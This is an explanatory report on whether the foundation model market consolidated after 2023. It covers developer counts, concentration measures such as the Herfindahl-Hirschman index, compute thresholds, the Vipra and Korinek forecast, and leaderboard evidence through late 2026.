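# Did the foundation model market consolidate, and does the number of developers matter for safety?

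## Counting developers and measuring concentration

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and so are some that generate images or transcribe speech. Developing one is expensive, mostly because of the computing power, data and specialist staff it takes, but serving each additional customer costs very little. Economists forecast in 2023 that one or a few producers would come to supply the most capable models because of this cost structure. That forecast can now be checked against more than three years of market history.

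Vipra and Korinek (2023) made that forecast in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* and also explained why the number of developers matters for safety as well as for prices. With fewer developers, each has less reason to skimp on safety to stay ahead of rivals, and governments have fewer companies to watch. But more of the economy then depends on each developer, so a flaw in one model, or its owner's decision to withdraw it, does wider damage. Testing either claim requires counting developers, and the count depends a great deal on who is counting and why.

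### From chips to applications

The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* divides the AI supply chain into five layers, with developers in the middle. At the top are the makers of specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are used to train and run models. Cloud companies buy these chips in bulk, house them in data centres and rent out time on them. Data is a separate layer because some of the most useful text, code and images are available only through exclusive deals. Developers use computing and data to "pre-train" a general model, then refine its behaviour with further training. At the bottom are the firms that build products on top of the models, such as chatbots, coding agents and office software.

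A developer can keep the model on servers it controls and charge those firms for each request, usually by the amount of text processed, or it can publish the model's trained parameters, called weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

The number of firms at one layer of the market is a poor guide to concentration at the layer above or below it. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the GPU market in 2023, and three providers had 74 per cent of the cloud market, according to a Bank for International Settlements paper cited by the OECD. Dozens of developers can therefore depend on one chip designer. Some companies also work at several layers. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and builds it into Gmail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the best-resourced frontier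 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

### Who is in the count

This report counts an organisation as a developer if it trains its own foundation model, but not if it only hosts or adapts someone else's. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by further training a small version of Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Because Alpaca is an adaptation, it does not make Stanford a developer.

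Counting every developer gives the largest number. In April 2026 the OECD found 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks and 453 active text models, so it matters whether a headline figure refers to companies or to models. A count of developers gives an organisation whose model hardly anyone uses the same weight as OpenAI, but it is still the relevant number for a government that wants to know about everybody with the skill and money to train a model.

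A narrower count includes only developers at the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models available at a given date. People agree on that definition more readily than on which models meet it. The OECD considers price as well as quality. Its "economic frontier" is a curve showing the cheapest text model at each level of quality in each month. A cheap model of middling quality can therefore be on the curve, and an excellent model drops off once a rival offers the same quality for less. Eight developers had reached the curve by 2026, but a ranking by capability alone could easily include different developers.

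*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts a model as near the frontier if its training used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run to date. The paper also calculates a limit on how many developers can train models at the largest scale. If the year's largest run uses a share *s* of all the computation used to train models released that year, at most 1/*s* developers can each complete a run of that size. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46 per cent of the total in 2020, so the limit was two developers. Google's Minerva used 15 per cent in 2022, so the limit was six. These shares come from a database of notable models, and any models missing from it would make the true shares smaller and the limits higher.

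The count of frontier developers is the right one for the claim about racing, because a developer two years behind gives the leader little reason to hurry.

Assessing the claim about dependence requires data on how much people use each developer's models, and there is little of it. Vipra and Korinek used estimated visits to chatbot websites in July 2023 and company valuations, neither of which measures sales. The OECD still described market shares as difficult to obtain in 2026. Open-weight models make use even harder to measure. If a bank downloads one and runs it on its own servers, the bank depends on that model, but the developer may earn nothing and may never learn of it. A count by revenue leaves such developers out, however widely people use their models.

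### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply before it releases a model, and several have chosen training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The amount above which a legal duty applies to a model is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

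The count depends heavily on the threshold. Kumar and Manning reported that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and only two had passed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold also captures more models each year as training runs grow. Based on the trends of the time, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Passing a threshold also doesn't settle who is subject to the law. A Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe falls outside the EU's rules, while a company that substantially modifies another firm's model may fall inside them.

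A more basic difficulty is that capable models need less computation than the thresholds assume. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Anyone who counted frontier developers by that threshold and looked only at those models would leave out one of the leaders. Since June, Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

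McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude. That casts some doubt on the earlier counts of 30 and two as well, since they rest largely on outside estimates. Developers usually keep their computation figures secret for competitive reasons.

### Concentration, consolidation and contestability

Even a perfect count would say little about how the market works. For that, economists use three separate ideas, which people often run together.

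Concentration is the share of a market's sales, usage or inputs that a few firms hold at a given time. Nvidia's dominance of the GPU market in 2023 is a clear example.

Consolidation is a rise in concentration over time, which happens when developers exit or merge, or when the leaders grow. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 put two possible rivals under one owner. Its merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 did not consolidate the market further, because Google already owned both laboratories.

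A contestable market is one that new firms can enter and where leaders can be displaced, however few firms it has. For example, the only airline on a route has to keep its fares down and its planes on time if other airlines could start flying there next month, but not if the airport has no free landing slots. The OECD's evidence suggests that the market for models in 2026 was both concentrated and contestable. In its brief, the OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", yet a typical model stayed on the economic frontier for only a few months before a better or cheaper one replaced it. The OECD also warns that control of chips, cloud services and data may make leading models harder to challenge in future.

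### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 (100 squared) when one firm has the whole market. With *n* firms, the index is lowest when their shares are equal, at 10,000/*n*. Squaring the shares gives large firms far more weight than small ones. A firm with 50 per cent of the market adds 2,500 points and a firm with 0.5 per cent adds 0.25, so a firm with a hundred times the sales has ten thousand times the effect on the index.

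Suppose three developers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market. Twenty new developers then enter and win half a per cent each, reducing the original three to 45, 27 and 18 per cent.

| | Share before | Squared | Share after | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 50 | 2,500 | 45 | 2,025 |
| Second developer | 30 | 900 | 27 | 729 |
| Third developer | 20 | 400 | 18 | 324 |
| Twenty entrants together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
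| **HHI** | | **3,800** | | **3,083** |

The number of developers has risen from 3 to 23, but the index has fallen by less than a fifth. Nearly all of that fall comes from the leaders losing market share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which has risen from 2.6 to 3.2.

American competition authorities would regard the example market as highly concentrated both before and after. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice shares with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The authorities presume that a merger in such a market is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points, unless the companies can rebut the presumption. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, which the example market also exceeds, and the 2023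 revision lowered it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept the 2023 version in force. It would take 63 entrants with half a per cent each, almost a third of the market in total, to bring the index under 1,800 through entry alone, assuming the three leaders lost share in proportion to their size.

The label itself carries no penalty. The presumption applies to mergers, so a developer that reaches half the market by winning customers does not trigger it.

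The index also depends on which developers are counted. Suppose that the twenty entrants all sell models well behind the frontier, and that an analyst treats frontier models as a separate market. The entrants drop out, the three leaders' shares are again 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the index returns to 3,800. The index also cannot be computed without reliable shares. With 47 developers, it could be anywhere from 213, if they are all the same size, to almost 10,000, if one of them has nearly the whole market. Where shares are hard to measure, or where a wide gap separates the main competitors from the rest, the merger guidelines allow the authorities to count the significant competitors instead. Both conditions plausibly hold for foundation models, and in the example the count would be three both before and after the entrants arrived.

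The index also doesn't measure change over time. A market that one firm has led for ten years can have the same HHI as one where the lead changes every few months, so a high HHI is no evidence that a market is closed to newcomers.

The index can also mislead about small acquisitions. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. If the largest developer in the example, with 45 per cent, buys one entrant with half a per cent, the index rises by 45 points. The leader could buy all twenty entrants one at a time without any deal raising the index by 100 points. It would then have 55 per cent of the market, and the index would be 4,078, higher than before anyone entered.

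## What was predicted in 2023, and on what economic reasoning

Vipra and Korinek published their forecast through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was six months old and still had a clear technical lead. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several can. They argued mostly from the cost of building and running a model, and also from advantages that could help early leaders keep newcomers out.

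### The cost argument

Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, costs far less, partly because the customer usually supplies the data, such as a hospital's treatment records. A developer pays to train a model once, and each request adds little cost, so the average cost per request falls as the model serves more requests. Economists call this economies of scale.

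Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training and $1 to serve each million tokens (word fragments). Spreading the training cost over all the tokens served gives an average total cost per million tokens of $11 at 10 trillion tokens and $2 at 100 trillion. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a serving cost of $10 per million tokens.

| Tokens served | Average cost per million, running cost $1 | Average cost per million, running cost $10 |
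|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $101 | $110 |
| 10 trillion | $11 | $20 |
| 100 trillion | $2 | $11 |
| 1,000 trillion | $1.10 | $10.10 |

Now suppose that customers want 100 trillion tokens in total and that the running cost is $1 per million tokens. One developer can serve them all for $200 million. Two developers that split the market spend $300 million in total, because each has to train a model. A newcomer that wins a tenth of the market has an average cost of $11 per million tokens, while the incumbent serving the rest has an average cost of $2.11 and can undercut the newcomer at a profit. Vipra and Korinek accepted that a single producer would be most efficient on cost alone, though it would also have a great deal of market power.

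The argument is much weaker if running costs are high. At $10 per million tokens, the newcomer's average cost is $20 and the incumbent's is $11.11, so the newcomer's cost is less than twice the incumbent's instead of five times. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek found running costs hard to estimate. OpenAI then charged $2 per million tokens of output through its cheapest ChatGPT service for programmers, and they could not tell whether that price covered its running costs. Their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), reported that OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for text from its GPT-4o model, roughly what outsiders thought it cost to produce.

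According to OECD evidence, a developer typically has a few months to recover its training costs before a better or cheaper model replaces its own. The $100 million is therefore more like an annual bill, usually larger each time, than a one-time cost like building a railway.

The same arithmetic limits how many developers a market can support. If developers earn a margin of *m* dollars over running costs on each million tokens, and customers buy *Q* million tokens, the market generates *mQ* dollars to pay for training. If each developer spends *F* on training, at most *mQ*/*F* of them can break even. At a price of $5 and a running cost of $1 per million tokens, sales of 100 trillion tokens yield $400 million, enough for four developers that each spend $100 million on training. If training costs double, the market can support only two, unless demand doubles as well.

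This is why Vipra and Korinek hedged. They wrote that the market could settle with "more than one market participant" despite its tendency towards natural monopoly, because foundation models might eventually be useful in every industry. Their forecast therefore depends on whether training costs or the size of the market grows faster, which they did not claim to know.

### How leaders could stay ahead

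A single model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, so its developer can spread the cost of training it over many industries. These economies of scope put a company that builds a model for only one industry at a disadvantage.

Vipra and Korinek were more cautious about first-mover advantages. They drew on a 2005 paper in which Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that the value of arriving first depends on how fast the technology and the market change. Vipra and Korinek thought that much of the recent progress in AI came from turning existing research into products, and that the market would grow faster than the technology. In those conditions, an early leader keeps its position only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. They added that if models became able to improve themselves, even a little at a time, the technology would change quickly and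 only leaders that invested still more would stay ahead.

Newcomers also have to compete for scarce computing power, data and staff. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek did not think the cost of matching 2023's models would deter entrants for long. They saw the cost of the next, larger model as the serious barrier. They cited an estimate that the computation used to train large models doubled about every ten months, and a projection that, on then-current trends, a single training run would cost more than the entire output of the US economy by 2036. The trend cannot continue that far, but it explains why they expected barriers to be much higher at the frontier than behind it.

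Data was a smaller problem in 2023 but a growing one. The public internet held about 100 trillion words, and no language model had been trained on more than 1.87 trillion. But by one estimate, developers could run out of professionally edited text as early as 2024. After that, companies with private stores of emails, documents and videos would have an advantage. Newcomers also have to pay engineers extra, because few want to leave a leading company for one that is behind.

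Developers behind the leaders could also no longer catch up cheaply by using the leaders' published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company released BERT openly the following year. In 2023 OpenAI kept the size and design of GPT-4 secret, citing both competition and safety, and Google withheld the same details about PaLM 2.

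Finally, the leading developers had ties to large technology companies that a newcomer would struggle to match. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Google was Anthropic's preferred one. Microsoft and Google were building models into their office software and planned to charge business customers $30 per user per month, which Vipra and Korinek saw as a possible sign of "an emerging duopoly". Several developers were offering their chatbots below cost, which a newcomer without a rich backer could not do for long.

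### What they forecast

Vipra and Korinek concluded that the frontier would stay concentrated while competition remained intense among smaller and less capable models. A few dominant firms might set the price of the leading models, and other firms would compete for the remaining demand. They also expected developers to integrate further with large technology companies, including suppliers of computing power and data and makers of the products people use.

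In their summary, Vipra and Korinek wrote that the market might settle with "a single, or a small number of, producers" at the frontier, but they did not give an exact number or a date. One or four frontier developers would fit that forecast, but fifteen would not. Nor would a market in which the leaders could never charge more than their running costs.

### "We have no moat"

Four months earlier, someone at Google had predicted nearly the opposite in an internal document. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked document as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* on the website of SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm, but said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors.

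Sernau was reacting to events after February 2023, when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models. Somebody leaked the weights within a week, and hobbyists and academics began to adapt them. Many used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which stores the changes to a model in matrices up to several thousand times smaller than the full updates. LoRA cut the cost of adapting models of popular sizes to about $100 and the time to less than a day. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Researchers at Berkeley asked people to compare ChatGPT with Koala, an adaptation that had cost $100 to train. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference.

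Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also thought secrecy would not help, because researchers regularly left Google for its rivals and took what they knew with them. He expected open-source models to "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed course. Meta was the clear winner, in his view, because so many people were improving its models for free.

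Vipra and Korinek replied that many of the impressive cheap models were imitations, trained on a stronger model's answers. They cited experiments in which Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that such models could match the stronger one on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. If that is right, a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning cannot replace millions of dollars of pre-training. Sernau's $100 figure also excludes what Meta had already spent on LLaMA.

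But this answers only half of the memo, because a company can also train a strong model from scratch and publish the weights, which involves no imitation. Vipra and Korinek conceded that open models might catch up in time, but said that somebody would still have to recover the cost of the computing power. They recognised that Meta could do so, because it earned its money from advertising and could benefit from better models without selling them. The disagreement is therefore about whether enough companies will keep paying to train models that they give away. Vipra and Korinek also conceded Sernau's point that owning the software and services other people build on might protect a company better than trade secrets do.

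### Warnings from competition authorities

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *AI Foundation Models* on 18 September 2023, the same month as Vipra and Korinek's paper. The CMA declined to predict a single outcome, writing that development could end up with a few large companies or with many small and medium-sized ones, and set out what would lead to each.

Consolidation was more likely if developers came to need private data, if models had to keep growing to stay competitive, or if most customers insisted on the best available performance. It was also more likely if one general model became good at everything without adaptation, because a few such models could then serve most users. Cheaper training methods made consolidation less likely, as did the many jobs, such as sorting customer reviews, that do not need a frontier model. The CMA also gave more weight than Vipra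 and Korinek to the disadvantages of going first. Early developers can spend heavily on a model that soon becomes obsolete, and later ones can learn from their mistakes.

The CMA was concerned about whether companies would keep releasing open models. One prominent contributor had told the CMA that it planned to stop developing foundation models after releasing several small ones. The FTC had warned on 29 June 2023 about "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company uses open software to attract business and then closes it off once customers depend on it.

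In *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the press release accompanying the report, CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell was blunter, warning of "a real risk" that the use of AI would be "dominated by a few players". This warning is hard to disprove, since a risk can be real even if the outcome never happens. It is easier to check the predictions of Sernau and of Vipra and Korinek, who said which way they thought the market would go.

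### The revision of 2024

Vipra and Korinek softened their language in the draft they presented in Brussels in April 2024, writing of a "tendency towards concentration" where the abstract had previously said natural monopoly. A summary of that draft, Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, still included a warning that one or two providers could control a significant portion of the entire economy.

The larger change came in October. Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 by September 2024, and by November Korinek and Vipra had raised the count to 16. They used the LMSYS leaderboard, on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Votes turn into scores by a method that comes from chess, in which a model that leads another by Δ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

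1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The count of 14 overstates how crowded the frontier was, because the bar was fairly low. In September 2024 the top model scored 1,316 and the original GPT-4 scored 1,186, so under the formula the top model would win about 68 per cent of comparisons between them. To be among the 14, a company only had to beat the original GPT-4, which was 18 months old and well behind the leaders. Five developers were within 50 points of the top, so even the fifth would win about 43 per cent of its comparisons with the first. Five is a better estimate of the number at the frontier, and it is close to what Vipra and Korinek had predicted. The count of 14 did refute any idea that GPT-4's lead would last.

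Prices were clearer evidence against the forecast. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 18 months, and according to many observers the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms that sell nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. They also pointed to xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as evidence that anyone with enough money could compete at the frontier.

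They did not abandon the cost argument. If prices fall to running costs, the margin in the formula above falls to zero and nobody recovers the cost of training. Investors may accept the losses for years because they hope to own the survivor. Korinek and Vipra thought many digital platforms had developed this way from the early 2000s, with a rush of entrants, years of losses and then a shake-out in which the market "tipped", as economists put it, to one or a few companies that were free to raise their prices.

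Foundation models share some of the features that made platforms tip. Economies of scale and scope are at least as large, and users are slow to switch. Network effects are much weaker, since ChatGPT is not much more useful to someone when their friends use it too. User conversations provide training data, but they are not the main source of improvement. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that extra data can help a trailing company more than the leader if the returns to data fall quickly enough.

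Korinek and Vipra added a force that platforms did not have, which they called the intelligence feedback loop. A developer with the best model for writing code can use it to build the next model faster and pull further ahead each time, as long as progress does not become too difficult too quickly. The CMA had already heard a similar suggestion in 2023 and classed it as speculative.

Korinek and Vipra wrote that as training became more expensive, the number of developers that a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast", but that the market itself was growing and it was unclear which effect would be larger. The final journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), still described competition as fierce and said that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards greater concentration.

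That makes the revised forecast more realistic but harder to test. A market with a dozen companies selling at cost could stay competitive or could later consolidate, and for a while the two cases look the same. They should differ later in whether developers leave and whether those that remain can then raise their prices.

### Predictions to test

The forecasts of 2023 and 2024 imply eight predictions that later evidence can support or contradict.

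1. **Only a handful of developers will be at the frontier at any one time.** This is Vipra and Korinek's central claim. A dozen developers with roughly equal models would contradict it, but three or four would not.
2. **The number at the frontier will fall as training becomes more expensive.** Korinek and Vipra expected this unless demand grew faster than costs, so a stable or rising number would suggest that demand had kept up.
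3. **Competition will remain intense behind the frontier.** There should be many developers of smaller or older models, with frequent releases and low prices.
4. **Frontier developers will be able to charge well above their running costs.** Years of price cuts without any recovery would count against it.
5. **Early leaders will keep their positions if they keep spending.** OpenAI could lose its lead without the market becoming less concentrated, so this needs a separate test from the first prediction.
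6. **Open-weight models will stay behind the best closed ones.** Sernau predicted the reverse, and that customers would stop paying for closed models. It is also possible that open models stay behind but are good enough for most customers, in which case each side was partly right.
7. **Developers will become more closely tied to large technology companies.** The evidence would be in who supplies their computing power, who invests in them and whose products carry their models.
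8. **One developer will pull away from the rest.** If the market is tipping because of a feedback loop, the gap between the best model and its nearest rival should widen from one generation to the next.

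## Counts of developers and models since 2023

Far more organisations offer language models now than when Vipra and Korinek made their forecast. The OECD counted 47 developers and 453 text models in April 2026, up from 9 developers and 22 models in January 2024. The average number of models per developer rose from about 2.4 to 9.6.

The OECD's starting figure of 9 developers looks low. Its count draws on models that cloud companies sell access to, while Epoch AI's table of tested models includes more than a dozen organisations that had released a language model by the end of 2023. Some of those organisations had only published downloadable weights. Part of the increase may come from cloud companies adding existing developers to their catalogues, but that cannot explain most of the rise to 47.

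Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a higher number in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account, they counted 43 "creators" of models at the start of 2025 and 85 by early December. Their count includes some firms that only modify other people's open models. It also includes every creator that has ever appeared on OpenRouter, so it cannot fall when a developer stops making models.

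Of the 85 creators, 75 released open-weight models and 10 kept their models closed. The cumulative count of closed-model creators had been 10 since April, so no new closed-model developer had appeared on OpenRouter for about eight months, while new open-weight developers kept appearing. This fits the 2023 forecast of a few leading developers followed by many others.

### How the OECD draws its economic frontier

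Eight developers were on the OECD's economic frontier in 2026, up from two in 2023. An earlier OECD paper, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2025), found five or six developers alternating on that frontier, including OpenAI and Meta.

To find the cheapest model at each level of quality in a given month, the OECD scores each text model on sale with a weighted index of standard tests, or benchmarks. It then works out a single price, because developers charge different amounts for the text a customer sends (input) and the text the model generates (output). The OECD's *AIKoD data*, the database behind the curve, assumes that three quarters of the tokens are input:

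Price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The coefficient adjusts for the extra text that reasoning models generate before they answer. A model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a combined price of $4 if the coefficient is 1 and $9 if it is 3. When several cloud companies sell the same model, the OECD averages their prices.

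The same method works with other data. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, publishes each model's score out of 100 and average cost per test task. These five models were on its *LLM Leaderboard* on 30 October 2026.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task | On the price-quality curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | $7.76 | Yes, it has the highest score |
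| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 | No, Gemini 4 Carbon is better and cheaper |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | $3.68 | No, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 46 for $0.36 on a lower setting |
| K2 Horizon 375B | Institute of Foundation Models | 18 | $0.00 | Yes, nothing cheaper is as good |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-highest score of any model, but it was not on the curve at its most expensive setting. K2 Horizon, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, was on the curve with less than a third of the top score.

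By this test, only four developers on the whole October leaderboard are on the curve: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Institute of Foundation Models. The OECD counted eight, but it used data from six months earlier and compared prices per token rather than cost per task. Cost per task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, so a model with a low price per token can drop off the curve if it uses many of them.

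### How long leaders last

Demirer and colleagues measured turnover by use, with daily data from January 2025 on the number of tokens that OpenRouter customers sent to and received from each model. The most-used model typically kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had accounted for 20 per cent of use four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

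OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies building apps, and programming made up nearly half of recent use. These companies may switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would. The researchers also had data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which offered fewer models but probably has larger, more established customers. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

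The lead in capability also changes quickly. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

But a new leading model often comes from the same developer as the one it replaces. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on the index: ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google's leads lasted 16 and 23 days, so OpenAI was in front for about 94 per cent of the time until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it on 9 June 2026. Some margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the exact order is doubtful. Even so, these results support Vipra and Korinek's expectation that an early leader could keep its position by continuing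 to invest, at least for three years.

### Who led in late 2026

Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum. The table gives the ten leading developers' best scores on Epoch's index, in data from 1 September 2026, and on the Artificial Analysis index on 30 October.

| Developer | Country | Epoch index | Points behind first | Artificial Analysis index | Points behind first |
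|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 162.5 | 0 | 58 | 1 |
| OpenAI | US | 161.7 | 0.8 | 57 | 2 |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | 5.2 | 46 | 13 |
| Google | US | 157.1 | 5.4 | 59 | 0 |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 6.1 | 34 | 25 |
| xAI | US | 156.2 | 6.3 | 35 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 7.3 | 32 | 27 |
| Meta | US | 155.2 | 7.3 | 50 | 9 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | 10.5 | 32 | 27 |
| Thinking Machines | US | 150.2 | 12.3 | 13 | 46 |

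On the Epoch index, the fifth developer was 6 points behind the first and the tenth was 12 behind. The order from third to eighth place means little, because the uncertainty ranges all overlap. On the Artificial Analysis index, three developers were within two points of each other, the fifth was 13 points behind, and the tenth, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, was 29 behind.

By 23 November the top three developers had changed places. Artificial Analysis then gave Anthropic's best model 65, OpenAI's 62 and Google's 61, while the best models from Meta and Moonshot still scored 50 and 46. Scores are much closer together in a ranking of models than in a ranking of developers, because each leading developer has several strong models. The fifth-ranked model scored 59 and the tenth 50.

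The two indices use different scales, so their points are not comparable. Several developers also released new models between September and October. The tests differ too. Raschka (2026), who tracks the designs of language models, lists the nine evaluations in the current Artificial Analysis index. They cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge in equal parts, mostly in English. The Epoch index draws on a wider and older set of benchmarks, including some results that developers published themselves. Epoch warns that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do this more aggressively, which would make their gap to the leaders look smaller than it is.

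Ordinary users see less difference between models. The voting leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used in 2024 is now called Arena. In March 2026 its top four companies were within 25 points of each other, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, followed by Alibaba with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. Under Arena's scoring formula, Anthropic's 79-point lead over DeepSeek means its model would win about 61 per cent of comparisons between the two. xAI scored above OpenAI on Arena but was more than six points behind it on the Epoch index in the same month. People voting on short answers may not notice differences that appear in long coding or research tasks.

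### One month, three months or a year behind

Since September 2024, the leading score on the Epoch index has risen by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month. Dividing a developer's gap from the leading score by the monthly rate gives a rough estimate of how many months behind it is.

| Furthest allowed behind the leader | Points | Developers on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 2: Anthropic and OpenAI |
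| Three months | 3.5 | 2: the same |
| Six months | 7 | 6: also Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI |
| One year | 14 | 10: also DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai and Thinking Machines |

The frontier looks like a duopoly with a three-month cutoff and a fairly crowded market with a one-year cutoff. The table also predates Google's Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis's October and November scores put Google in the leading group, which would then have three members.

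*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to convert scores into a gap in months: compare the trailing model with the record-setting model just above it, with the one just below it, or with a trend line through the leaders' scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score on 5 March, which puts Kimi K3 4.4 months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, the record-setting model just below Kimi K3, came out on 5 February, which makes the gap 5.3 months. Epoch's trend line reached 157.3 around 10 February, for a gap of 5.1 months. The blogger prefers the trend line because it treats leaders and followers alike, but it can hide a sudden change of pace.

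The number of developers within one month of the best score can depend on how the gap is measured. At the usual pace of progress, OpenAI's best score was less than a month behind Anthropic's. But Anthropic had passed OpenAI's best score almost three months before 1 September, so a count by date would include only Anthropic.

By the same measure, only Anthropic was within a year of OpenAI, the leader, at the end of 2023. Progress was slower then, at about 6 points a year, so a developer had to be within 6 points of the leader to be within a year of it. The number of developers within a year of the leader, including the leader, therefore rose from two to ten in less than three years, although training became much more expensive. That is evidence against the second prediction, that rising costs would shrink the field. The first prediction, that there would be a handful of developers at the frontier,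 has held up only under a strict definition of the frontier.

There is little sign so far of one developer moving far ahead of the others, the last of the eight predictions. OpenAI led its nearest rival by about 5 points at the end of 2023, and Anthropic led by less than 1 point in September 2026.

### The United States and China

Six of the ten developers in the Epoch ranking are American and four are Chinese. The ten highest on the Artificial Analysis index in October were split evenly between the two countries. So an American law on how companies train models would cover only about half of the leading developers.

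The highest-placed developer outside the United States and China was Mistral, in France. It was 20 points behind the leader on the Epoch index, or well over a year of progress at the current pace, and 33 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The OECD reports that the United States and China develop the overwhelming majority of leading models and that AI investment is concentrated there too. It estimates that AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than twice that of the other OECD countries.

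### What a count leaves out

The most capable models are not always the most used. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers tended to choose models close to the frontier, whereas much weaker models dominated translation and role-play. At least 90% of the tokens they studied came from models well short of the most capable one.

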